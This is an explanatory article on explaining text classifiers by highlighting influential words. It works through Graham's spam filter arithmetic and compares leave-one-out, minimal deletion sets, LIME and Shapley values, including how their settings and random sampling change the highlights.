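# Highlighting keywords to explain text classifiers

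## What does it mean to explain a text classifier by highlighting words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of several classes, such as spam and not spam, or threat and no threat. It usually computes a score for the text and compares that score with a threshold. It learns how to compute the score from a training corpus, a large collection of texts that people have labelled with the correct class. Classifiers filter mail, keep advertisements off objectionable web pages, and sort legal and medical documents, and people affected by their decisions often want a reason. One common way to give a reason is a highlight, which marks the most influential words in the text, usually with colour.

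Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a spam filter he wrote for his own mail. The filter scored messages from 0 to 1 and treated anything above .9 as spam. One message barely crossed that threshold, at .9027. Graham could explain exactly why, because the filter used only fifteen words from any message and he could print them all. Hardly any classifier in use today can be explained so completely. In this message, seven words counted towards spam: "madam", "promotion", "republic", "enter", "quality", "investment" and "valuable". The other eight, including "sorry" and "standardization", counted against it.

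### From labelled messages to a score

Training starts by cutting each text into tokens, the units a classifier takes as input. A token may be a whole word or part of one. Graham's tokens were runs of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs. He collected them from the headers and hidden formatting code as well as the visible text, and so found that "ff0000", the code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

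Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, set out the usual next step. The developer builds a table with one row for each document and one column for each word in the vocabulary, and each cell holds the number of times that word occurs in that document. Often the developer then multiplies each count by log(*n*/*n*ⱼ), where *n* is the number of documents and *n*ⱼ the number that contain word *j*, so that rare words weigh more than common ones. A learning procedure searches for a rule that turns a row of the table into a score and agrees with the labels as often as possible. The simplest kind of rule is linear. It gives every word a fixed weight *w* and adds up the weights of the words in the document, each multiplied by its cell *x*:

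score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

The threshold is a separate choice that depends on which mistake is worse. Graham thought that, for most users, losing a legitimate message was about ten times worse than receiving a spam, and he biased his whole filter toward protecting legitimate mail.

Every weight in a linear rule is visible, but reading the whole rule doesn't help much. Martens and Provost put the number of word variables in such models at ten thousand to a million. Developers commonly print the words with the highest weights, but the page that a customer is complaining about may contain none of them. For more complicated models, researchers have long extracted a set of if-then rules, or a decision tree, that mimics the model as closely as possible. Martens and Provost object that the extracted rules leave some decisions unexplained, and that a tree small enough to read cannot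 include thousands of words.

Neural networks are even harder to explain. A network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes those lists through many layers of simple units, each combining the outputs of many units in the layer below. The weights in the middle layers don't correspond to particular words, so you can't print a list of words with their weights. Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist, told Nautilus that to claim some understanding of one network with more than 60 million weights, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". Many of the language models that now classify text are far larger.

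### One decision, or all of them

A global explanation describes how a classifier behaves over all the texts it could be given, while a local explanation accounts for one decision. Martens and Provost cite credit scoring as a field that requires global explanations, because regulators want every possible decision to be justifiable before a lender uses the model. Lenders therefore keep to linear models with a few familiar variables, even where other models predict better. Martens and Provost's own case was web advertising, which calls for local explanations because a customer or manager asks why the classifier blocked a particular page.

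A highlight is a local explanation, and a good global one can't replace it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that features that matter overall may not matter near a particular case, and vice versa. In Graham's mail, the word "Lisp", a programming language, was such strong evidence that a message wasn't spam that he compared it to a password. But it played no part in classifying messages that didn't contain it.

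A highlight usually marks the tokens with the largest attribution scores. An attribution score is a number, positive or negative, that estimates how important a token was to the prediction. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), writes the scores as a list **a** = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. The meaning of a highlight depends on how these scores are computed and on what it would mean for them to be correct.

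### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier relied on, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a human reader. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that many researchers confused the two or didn't say which one they were measuring, and they considered the confusion dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case, presumably worse than an explanation that looks odd and puts the judge on guard.

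An explanation can help people even when it is false, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a system highlights random nouns and verbs whenever the classifier is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the highlights that look sensible and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve. Every highlight would still be false, since the classifier never relied on those tokens. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is therefore a third quality that has to be tested separately from the other two.

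Jacovi and Goldberg say a person can't judge faithfulness by looking, because someone who understood the classifier well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. People can only report whether the marked words seem like good reasons, which is a judgment of plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes a stronger position and treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, because people give explanations to justify and persuade as well as to inform. On that view, designing explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue.

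A word that looks out of place in an explanation can still be one the classifier relied on. Martens and Provost explained why a classifier had labeled a web page as adult by listing six words whose removal would change the label. The list included "welcome" alongside more obvious words such as "erotic". Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, so "welcome" was a real cue. Omitting it would have made the explanation more plausible but less faithful to the classifier.

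### A filter whose word list is the calculation

Graham's filter is a good first case because anyone can check it with a pocket calculator. He started with about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones and counted how often each token occurred in each pile. If a token occurred *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, its spam probability was

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (2*g*/*G* + *b*/*B*)

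Graham capped each fraction at 1 and kept the resulting probability between .01 and .99. He doubled the count from legitimate messages to favour legitimate mail. A word that occurs 40 times in 4,000 spams and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate messages gets a probability of .01/(.005 + .01), or about .67; without the doubling it would get .8. He did not calculate individual probabilities for very rare tokens, and he settled on .4 by trial and error for words new to the filter.

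When a new message arrived, the filter looked up its tokens and kept the fifteen whose probabilities lay furthest from one half in either direction. It then combined them:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)]

For example, a message might contain only three such words, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The product of the probabilities is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, and the product of one minus each probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016. So *P* = 0.144/(0.144 + 0.016) = 0.144/0.160 = 0.9. Graham's filter flagged only messages above 0.9, so this one would just get through.

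The result equals the first word's own probability because the other two words, at 0.8 and 0.2, are equally far from one half on opposite sides and cancel. The formula multiplies the words' odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are 9, 4 and 1/4. The product is 9, and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 0.9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The classifier is called additive because each word then adds or subtracts its own fixed amount, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], no matter which other words are in the sum.

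Here is the same sum for the message that scored .9027, with natural logarithms worked out from Graham's probabilities.

| Word | Spam probability | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| madam | .99 | +4.60 |
| promotion | .99 | +4.60 |
| republic | .99 | +4.60 |
| enter | .91 | +2.28 |
| quality | .89 | +2.11 |
| investment | .86 | +1.79 |
| valuable | .82 | +1.54 |
| very | .15 | −1.75 |
| organization | .12 | −1.95 |
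| people's | .09 | −2.31 |
| supported | .09 | −2.31 |
| sorry | .08 | −2.41 |
| standardization | .07 | −2.53 |
| mandatory | .05 | −3.00 |
| shortest | .05 | −3.00 |

Before rounding, the seven spam words add 21.51 and the eight innocent ones subtract 19.28. The total is 2.23, just above the 2.20 that corresponds to the threshold of .9. Highlighting only the spam words would be accurate about each of them but would hide how close the decision was.

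Graham called "enter" "a genuine miss". The word had a high probability because it appeared in instructions for unsubscribing, but this message used it innocently. The verdict still depended on it, because the other fourteen words alone give a probability of about .49, well short of the threshold (in practice the filter would have filled the gap with a sixteenth word). So an explanation of why the filter called the message spam has to include "enter", even though the word is a bad reason for calling it spam.

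The formula rests on doubtful assumptions. It follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, only if spam and legitimate mail are equally likely beforehand and words occur independently of one another within each kind. Real words aren't independent; "madam" tends to come after "dear sir or". These assumptions can make the filter wrong about a message, but the list of words is still an accurate explanation of the filter, because the filter computed its number from exactly those words using this formula.

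The filter also ignored every word outside the fifteen. Graham reports in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that someone mailed him his own article, which is full of spam vocabulary, and the filter let it through. The article had other words that indicated innocent mail more strongly than the spam words indicated spam, so the filter left the spam words out of its calculation. A list of the fifteen words therefore omits nothing that affected this filter's decision except the numbers attached to them.

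Even here, other lists are possible. Another of Graham's spams contained more than fifteen tokens at .99, and the filter used the first fifteen it found. A different fifteen of them would have produced the same score. *Explainability*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, states more generally that one prediction can have several partial explanations that are all correct but convey different information.

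Mail programs used this sort of arithmetic to highlight words. The documentation of POPFile, a mail filter that sorted messages into "buckets", describes a history page that displayed the full text of a message and coloured each word used for classification according to the bucket it favoured most. POPFile's *How do I interpret the bucket probability in the detailed message history* explains that the program added up the scores of the words to get each bucket's score, so the coloured words were the ones that contributed to the total.

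### When the words stop adding up

Graham saw the limits of scoring single words. In his data, "offers" had a spam probability of .96. He expected that if the filter counted pairs of words, "special offers" would have a probability of .99 and "approach offers", as in "this approach offers", .1 or less. The same word would then be strong evidence of spam in one message and strong evidence against it in another. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one word depends on which other words are present. No single number for "offers" can describe it, and highlighting "offers" alone doesn't show how the neighbouring word changed its effect.

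Graham's next filter split tokens more finely, so the same visible word could have different effects. *Better Bayesian Filtering* gives "free" a spam probability of about .65 in the body of a message and about .98 in the subject line, and gives "free!!" .9999. The first filter had treated all of these as one token with a probability of .7602. The new filter still multiplied fixed numbers, so the exact tokens with their numbers would still have been a complete account of its decision. Highlighting only the word "free" would not have shown which probability the filter used.

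In a neural network, the effect of any word can depend on any other word in the text. Suppose a phishing detector gives a message a score of .9 if it contains both "verify" and "password", and .1 otherwise. Deleting either word from a message with both lowers the score by .8. But the two words together raised the score by only .8, so giving each word .8 credits them with twice the total. Splitting the credit evenly gives each word .4, which no longer matches the effect of deleting it. Someone has to choose a convention for assigning credit, and different conventions lead to different highlights. Sun gives an example from fact-checking, where a program compares a claim with a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both, and separate scores for the two occurrences don't show that match.

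Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to an assumption behind every heat map, their term for a text coloured by attribution scores. It is the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. They report it as a working assumption of the field but don't endorse it. Graham's filter is built so that the assumption holds. In a network, it may hold roughly for one message and fail for the next. This is partly why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful. An explanation simpler than the classifier must leave something out, so every method will eventually fail a strict yes-or-no test.

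A deeper objection, raised by some philosophers, is that many methods explain a classifier with a second, simpler system that works quite differently, so the result can only be an after-the-fact rationalization. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* replies that explanations should be judged by the understanding they provide, and draws on philosophy of science to argue that such methods can provide it. The comparison with science seems fair up to a point, since physicists learn a lot from models they know are simplified. But physicists also check those models against measurements, and highlights need a similar check before anyone relies on them.

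### Where the terrorist e-mail came from

Word highlighting would probably have remained a convenience of mail programs if classifiers had stayed simple. People began to hope for more from it in the 2010s, when neural networks replaced simpler classifiers and people imagined using them for decisions where a wrong answer could ruin someone. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method called LIME, which explains any classifier by deleting random words from a message many times and fitting a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. They gave medical diagnosis and terrorism detection as examples of decisions that nobody should take "on blind faith". In his April 2016 blog post *LIME*, Ribeiro makes this more personal by having the reader imagine a machine "deciding if I am a suspect of terrorism". Neither text describes an actual terrorism detector. Their example of an explanation comes from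 medicine, where a program predicts flu and the doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" marked in favour and "no fatigue" marked against.

A year later, Will Knight (2017) used e-mail as the example in "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", an *MIT Technology Review* article that discussed the work of Carlos Guestrin, one of LIME's inventors. Knight asked readers to imagine a system that recognizes messages from terrorists. It "might use many millions of messages" in its training and decision-making, he wrote, but the method from Guestrin's group could highlight certain keywords in a message. This example was also hypothetical, and later readers who take it for a report of a working detector have misread it.

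DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had just chosen thirteen projects for a programme on explainable AI, and Knight reports that some of them could build on Guestrin's work. David Gunning, who ran the programme, told Knight that machine-learning systems often produce many false alarms, so an intelligence analyst needs help to see why a recommendation was made. According to the Institute for the Future, Gunning traced the programme back to one such analyst, who had complained to him about the recommendations she was getting from big-data software.

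Knight also warned that explanations of this kind "will always be simplified", and that vital information may be lost. Nine years later, Sun's thesis still describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of what happens inside a model. Part of the simplification in LIME is deliberate. Ribeiro and colleagues limit each explanation to *K* words because no reader can take in hundreds of contributing words at once. Graham's limit of fifteen words applied to the classification itself, so his filter ignored the rest, whereas a classifier explained by LIME still uses the words that the explanation omits.

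Highlighting a word also doesn't show the training messages that gave it its weight. Knight's contrast between millions of messages and a few keywords brings out this loss, which affects even Graham's filter. "Republic" counted so heavily in the message that scored .9027 because it appeared often in Nigerian scam letters, and once or twice in spams that mentioned Korea and South Africa. Graham could find this out because he had both collections of mail on his own computer. Someone who saw only the highlighted word would know that it had counted, but would have to guess why.

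## How does deleting words reveal which ones mattered?

Graham could read each word's effect directly from his filter. With most classifiers, people have to measure it by deleting some words, running the classifier again and seeing how much the score changes. This doesn't require seeing the weights, so it works on a neural network or on a commercial service that returns only a score. Four well-known methods are leave-one-out, minimal sets, LIME and Shapley values. They differ in which words they delete together and how they turn the new scores into a highlight.

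An invented example shows the differences. Two spam classifiers, A and B, score the message "Claim your free prize today" using only the words "free" and "prize". Both flag any message that scores above .5. A gives .8 only if both words are present, while B gives .8 if at least one is. Otherwise, the score is .1.

| Words left in the message | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| "free" and "prize" | .8 | .8 |
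| "free" only | .1 | .8 |
| "prize" only | .1 | .8 |
| neither | .1 | .1 |

### One word at a time

Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and puts it back before deleting the next. The attribution score of word *i* is the resulting fall in the classifier's score *f*:

*a*ᵢ = *f*(message) − *f*(message without word *i*)

A message of *M* words takes *M* + 1 runs of the classifier, so this method needs the least computation of the four. Under A, deleting either word lowers the score from .8 to .1, so each word gets .7. Under B, deleting either word leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there, so each word gets 0. The highlight for B would be blank, even though B flagged the message because of those two words.

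Real classifiers can behave as B does. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gave language models routine hospital notes to classify, with an instruction to treat a note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When a note contained both, deleting one left the probability of "emergency" at .97 or higher. Leave-one-out gave the code words only 71 per cent of the top two places on average. Spam is full of this kind of repetition, since spammers who offer a prize usually also write that it is free, that you have won and that you should claim it now.

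Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem with an additive classifier such as Graham's filter. Deleting a word changes the log-odds by the amount that word contributed, provided that no other word takes its place among those the filter scores.

### The smallest deletion that changes the verdict

Martens and Provost thought that a score for every word was the wrong kind of answer for long documents. A list of a thousand numbers doesn't tell a customer which combination of words got a page blocked. They look instead for a minimal set, a set of words whose joint deletion changes the class, while deleting only some of them does not. Write *C*(*D*) for the class of document *D*, and *D* \ *E* for the document after every occurrence of the words in *E* has gone. Then *E* is a minimal set if

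*C*(*D* \ *E*) ≠ *C*(*D*), and *C*(*D* \ *E*′) = *C*(*D*) for every smaller set *E*′ inside *E*

Classifier A has two minimal sets, "free" alone and "prize" alone, while classifier B has only one, which contains both words. Of the four methods, only this one gives a useful result for both classifiers and distinguishes between them.

A document can have many minimal sets. Graham's message that scored .9027 was so close to the threshold that deleting any one of its seven spam words would have let it through (again if no other word took the empty place), so it had seven minimal sets of one word each. Someone who saw only "madam" highlighted would learn that deleting it would let the message through, but not that deleting "valuable" would do the same.

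The number of candidate sets grows very fast with their size. A document with 100 different words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and almost four million sets of four. Martens and Provost therefore wrote a best-first search. It starts by deleting each word alone and recording the new score. If the class changes, that word is an explanation. Otherwise, the search takes the word whose deletion lowered the score most and tries deleting it with each of the other words. It then extends the best set found so far, of whatever size, by one word in the same way. It skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found, since such a set can't be minimal. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, 30 by default.

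For a linear classifier, the first explanation this search finds is always one of the smallest possible. Deleting a set of words lowers the score by the sum of their fixed contributions, and the search deletes the words with the largest contributions first. If it needs *k* words to reach the threshold, the top *k* − 1 words weren't enough. No other *k* − 1 words have a larger sum, so no set of that size can change the class. The same argument holds if the classifier turns its sum into a probability, because that doesn't change how documents rank.

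The argument fails when words interact. Under B, deleting any single word of "Claim your free prize today" leaves the score at .8, so the search has no basis for choosing which word to extend. It might extend "claim" first, then "claim" and "free", and finally report "claim", "free" and "prize", which isn't minimal because "claim" is unnecessary. Martens and Provost added a step that tries to remove words from each explanation, though it never removed any in their experiments. They also tried replacing words in an explanation with fewer other words. This took up to two hours per explanation and shortened fewer than 1 per cent of them, by one word each.

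The main test used 25,706 web pages, half of them adult, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. The page in the "welcome" example contained 36 different words and scored 1.048, where anything above zero counted as adult. Deleting "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" lowered the score to −0.008. The search found two more sets of six in about a second, which replaced "enter" with "erotica" in one and "kinky" in the other. A display that shows only the first set would mark "enter" and leave "kinky" unmarked, even though both sets meet the definition equally well.

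When Martens and Provost allowed explanations of up to 30 words, they could explain 84 per cent of the flagged pages they examined for a linear classifier and 82 per cent for a nonlinear one. The smallest explanations averaged 15.1 words for the linear classifier and 11.1 for the nonlinear one. Explaining a page took three or four seconds for the linear classifier and almost three minutes for the nonlinear one, which was slower to run and had to be rerun for every deletion. They measured these times on an ordinary desktop computer more than a decade ago.

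Some of the clearest cases had no explanation because they contained so many adult words that deleting 30 of them still left the score above the threshold. Pages that the linear classifier had wrongly flagged were easier to explain than those it had rightly flagged, which is useful because people mostly ask for explanations when they think the classifier has made a mistake. Of the wrongly flagged pages, 90 per cent had an explanation, with an average length of 9.2 words, compared with 76 per cent and 15.3 words for the rightly flagged pages. The explanation for one harmless page consisted of only two words, "searches" and "airline".

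The method also works on pages that a classifier should have flagged but didn't. Martens and Provost found explanations for all 46 adult pages that their linear classifier had missed. It missed one of them only because of the words "watch" and "bikini", which it had counted as evidence of a harmless page.

### Random deletions and a weighted sum

LIME deletes many words at once, at random. Ribeiro and colleagues set out the procedure for text as follows.

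1. List the different words in the message and describe each shortened version by a row of ones and zeros, with *z*ᵢ = 1 if word *i* is still there and 0 if it isn't.
2. Choose at random how many words to keep and which ones. Do this *N* times (they used 5,000 in a timing test).
3. Run the classifier on every version to get its score *f*(*z*).
4. Give each version a weight π(*z*) that is larger the closer the version is to the original message.
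5. Find the weighted sum *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ that makes the total error, Σ π(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², as small as possible while using no more than *K* words.

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the attribution scores. Testing every choice of *K* words would take too long, so LIME first runs the Lasso, a fitting procedure that sets most weights to zero. LIME then keeps *K* of the words with nonzero weights and fits their weights again. With 5,000 versions of a text and a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, the whole procedure took under three seconds on a laptop.

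eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a free software library, shows what the shortened versions look like. The message is about kidney stones, and the classifier gives it a probability of .995 of belonging to a medical newsgroup. One of the 5,000 versions begins "As my kidney, isn' any can". Nobody would write this, but the classifier returns a probability for it anyway, and LIME learns from that probability. The highlighted words included "kidney", "stones", "medication" and "pain". When the tutorial's author deleted these and two others, the probability of the medical newsgroup fell to .376, so the classifier did depend on them.

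With only "free" and "prize" to delete, there are four versions, so random sampling is unnecessary. If all four have the same weight, a word's score is the classifier's average score with the word minus its average score without it. Under A, the versions with "free" average (.8 + .1)/2 = .45 and those without it average .1, so "free" scores .35. Under B, the averages are .8 and .45, so "free" also scores .35. "Prize" has the same score as "free" in both cases.

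LIME's two formulas differ only in *w*₀, which is −.075 for A and .275 for B, so they predict scores of .625 and .975 for the full message. Both classifiers actually gave it .8. A highlight doesn't normally show these predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well the formula fits, and eli5 reports two such measures. But an overall measure of error wouldn't help here, because both formulas are off by .175 on all four versions of the message. They differ only in direction, with one too high and the other too low on each version.

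### Every order in which the words could arrive

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on games with several players and were designed to divide a joint result fairly among them. To explain a text classifier, the method treats each word as a player. It starts from an empty message, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the classifier's score. A word's effect depends on which words are already there, so the method averages it over every possible order.

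Under A, if "free" arrives first it adds nothing and "prize" then adds .7. If "prize" arrives first, "free" adds the .7. Each word averages .35. Under B, whichever word arrives first adds .7 and the second adds nothing, so each word again averages .35. For a message with *M* words the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *v*(*S*) is the classifier's score for a message containing only the words in *S*, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out word *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

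The scores always add up to the full message's score minus the empty message's score. In the example, that difference is .7 under both classifiers, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.4 under A and 0 under B. Many people like this property because they can read the scores as shares of the classifier's output.

The cost is high. A message of 20 words has 1,048,576 different sets of words, and each extra word doubles the number. One way to save time is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee found a better one, which they called KernelSHAP and presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem much like LIME's, if the weights are chosen correctly. As *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes it, the problem is to minimize

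Σ μ(*S*)[β₀ + Σ βᵢ − *v*(*S*)]²

where the inner sum covers the words in *S* and the outer sum covers every set except the empty and the full one. The formula must match the classifier exactly on those two. The weight of a set of *s* words is

μ(*S*) = (*M* − 1) / [(number of sets of size *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)]

In a ten-word message, a set of one word or nine words has a weight of .1, and a set of five has a weight of about .0014. Nearly empty and nearly full sets get equally high weights because they show a word's effect most clearly, either alone or added to almost all the other words. LIME gives nearly empty versions very little weight because they are far from the original message.

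KernelSHAP has to assign "free" and "prize" two numbers that add up to .7 and bring its formula's predictions as close as possible to the scores of the two one-word versions. Under both classifiers, each word gets .35, so the formula predicts .45 for a message with only one of the words. The actual score is .1 under A and .8 under B.

KernelSHAP also has to sample when a message is long. The software described in *shapr* (2025) draws sets of words at random in proportion to their weights and always includes the empty and the full message. According to work cited in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), the estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of Lundberg and Lee's article, compared this fitting method with sampling orders on two decision trees. The fitting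 method came much closer to the true values with the same computational effort.

### Two rules behind one highlight

These are the results of all four methods on the same message.

| Method | Classifier A (needs both words) | Classifier B (needs either word) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | .7 for each word | 0 for each word |
| Minimal sets | "free" alone; "prize" alone | "free" and "prize" together |
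| LIME, equal weights | .35 for each word | .35 for each word |
| Shapley values | .35 for each word | .35 for each word |

Shapley values and LIME with equal weights produce the same highlight for classifiers A and B, which follow different rules. Both methods' arithmetic is correct, but each word has the same average effect under A as under B, and an average can't show when the effect occurs. Delaunay notes that Shapley values also split the credit equally between two planted code words whether the instruction requires both or either one.

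The difference matters when someone acts on the highlight. A shop that finds its newsletter in the spam folder might see "free" and "prize" marked equally and remove "free". The next newsletter would then get through under A but not under B. Under A, the shop can still use "free" in later newsletters as long as it doesn't mention a prize, while under B it can't use the word at all.

Leave-one-out distinguishes the two rules in this example only because its scores for B are all zero, and it would also give zeros to words that B ignores. Minimal sets do better here, but they depend only on whether the score passes the threshold. If the threshold were .9, neither classifier would flag the message, so the same words would no longer explain anything.

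### Settings that change the highlight

Choosing a method still leaves several details to settle, and software usually sets them without showing the reader. Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed about a hundred works in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. They recommend that anyone who publishes a highlight also publish the choices behind it.

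LIME weights each version of the message by its closeness to the original, and these weights have a large effect on the example. If the full message has a weight of 1, each one-word version .5 and the empty version .1, each word gets .56 under A and .14 under B, instead of .35 under both. If the weight of the empty version shrinks to zero, the scores become .7 under A and 0 under B, the same as with leave-one-out. So LIME can behave almost like an average over all deletions or almost like leave-one-out, depending on a setting that few readers of a highlight know about.

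Ribeiro and colleagues give each version a weight of π = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the version's distance from the original and σ is the setting. For text, they suggest cosine distance. If every word occurs once, a version that keeps a share *r* of the words is at a distance of 1 − √*r*. With σ = .5, a version that keeps half the words has a weight of .71 and one that keeps a tenth has .15. Halving σ reduces these weights to .25 and less than .001. No value of σ is obviously correct. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical study of LIME for tables of numbers, proves that changing one parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

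A program can remove a word by deleting it or by masking it with a neutral placeholder. Deletion moves all the later words forward, which can change the score even when the deleted word was irrelevant. eli5 gives the example of a classifier that checks for a particular word in third place, so deleting the second word changes the score. Masking keeps the other words where they were, but it adds a symbol that the classifier may not have seen in its training data.

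Delaunay compared deleting words with masking them, which means replacing them with a placeholder, on a small language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting random words lowered the probability of the model's answer by .195 on average, and masking them lowered it by .297. For the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest, deletion had the larger effect, lowering the probability by .658 compared with .584 for masking. The placeholder apparently disrupted this model even when it replaced unimportant words, which made important words harder to pick out. Models trained with placeholders throughout may well react differently.

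A third option is to replace the missing word with others that could have appeared there. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacements drawn without regard to the remaining words and replacements that fit them. The two give the same Shapley values only if the words occur independently of one another, and in real messages they don't. With fitting replacements, "prize" might often be put back after "claim your free", so deleting it would seem to matter less.

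A program can delete whole words or the smaller tokens that many classifiers read. In Delaunay's tests, the choice made little difference overall (measures of faithfulness differed by at most .03), but it can change an individual highlight. Suppose a classifier reads "prize" as two tokens, "pri" and "ze", and recognizes the word only if both are present. Under A, the Shapley values of "free", "pri" and "ze" are .23 each, so "prize" gets twice the credit of "free". Under B, "free" gets .47 and the two parts get .12 each, so "free" gets twice the credit of "prize". Within each rule, the two words play the same part, so the imbalance comes entirely from splitting "prize" into two tokens.

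Some classifiers use pieces of text smaller than words, such as the sequences of four or five characters used by one in eli5's tutorial. When LIME deleted whole words, it produced a sensible-looking highlight for this classifier, and its formula agreed with the classifier on about 92 per cent of the test versions, weighted by closeness to the original message. But the highlight was misleading because it couldn't show that the classifier relied on only the first part of "medication". Deleting single characters revealed this, but the results were noisy and agreement fell to 56 per cent. Raising it to 86 per cent took 50,000 versions, which made explaining one message slower than training the classifier.

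**Probability or log-odds.** When a probability is close to 1, deleting strong evidence may barely change it, so the evidence can look unimportant. Delaunay describes a hospital note with two signs of an emergency, either of which would be enough. Deleting one lowers the log-odds, the quantity that Graham's filter adds up, from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from .989 to .943. If the log-odds had started at .85, the same drop of 1.7 would have lowered the probability from .70 to .30. Measuring the change in log-odds treats the two deletions as equal, which makes it clearly the better scale for Graham's filter. It doesn't help with A and B, which only return .8 or .1, because each word has a Shapley value of 1.79 under both on the log-odds scale.

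### Running LIME twice

Leave-one-out gives the same result every time if the classifier does. LIME and KernelSHAP usually don't, because each run draws new random versions of the message. In the small example, suppose LIME draws ten versions and gets the full message three times, each one-word version three times and the empty message once. If all ten count equally, each word gets .47 under A and .23 under B. A different ten would give different numbers, and in a long message such changes can alter which words reach the top *K*.

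LIME can pick different features each time it explains the same case, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought it was "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant versions have little weight. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, asking for the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and the other two varied. The dataset was a table of measurements, but a text usually has many more words than such a table has columns, so there is no reason to expect LIME to be more stable on text.

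*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) provides the most direct evidence on text. It tested three widely used neural classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on three collections of texts of different lengths. It compared LIME's explanations at the default of 5,000 versions with explanations of the same texts at other settings between 1,000 and 7,000. Changing the number reduced the similarity of the explanations by 16 to 28.5 per cent on average, with larger reductions for longer texts. For film reviews, the explanations became especially unstable below 4,000 versions, where even a small change in the number could produce a very different result. Some of the difference presumably comes from drawing new random versions, and would have appeared even if the number had stayed at 5,000.

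Delaunay measured how well smaller samples reproduced the ranking from a sample of 1,024. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order. For questions with several possible answers, the correlations were as follows.

| Versions sampled | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | .62 | .67 |
| 256 | .73 | .79 |
| 512 | .79 | .84 |

At 512 versions, LIME's top fifth of the words still differed from the reference by nearly a quarter, and KernelSHAP's by about a sixth. These are averages over only ten texts, and the reference rankings were estimates, so KernelSHAP's small advantage may not hold elsewhere.

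Drawing more versions of the text is the obvious remedy, but it costs money and takes time. Most of LIME's running time goes into running the classifier, as *BayLIME* (2020) points out, so the easiest way to speed LIME up is to draw fewer versions, which makes the explanations less consistent. It is also hard to know in advance how many versions will be enough. *GLIME* (2023) proves that a certain number guarantees a result close to what LIME would reach with unlimited versions, but that number includes the factor 2⁴ᵈ, where *d* is the number of features. For ten words, that factor alone is over a trillion. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer versions are often enough in practice. *S-LIME* proposes adding versions until a statistical test indicates that the choice of features is stable.

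A simpler precaution, described in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), is to run LIME several times and record how often each word ranks among the top few. If "prize" is highlighted in all twenty runs and "today" in six, readers can put more trust in "prize", but a program that displays a single run gives both words the same colour.

Repeated runs of LIME can't reveal poorly chosen settings. With enough samples, its word scores approach fixed values, for which *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a formula. But those values depend on the closeness weighting, so two programs with different values of σ can highlight different words, even if each gives the same result on every run.

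## Can gradients, attention or the model's own account pick out the words?

Deletion methods need only a classifier's scores, but they may need thousands of scores to explain one message. Gradients and attention weights are quicker to use but require access to the inside of a neural network. A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each word, and attention weights are numbers that many networks already compute for every word. If the classifier is a large language model, you can also ask it which words determined its answer.

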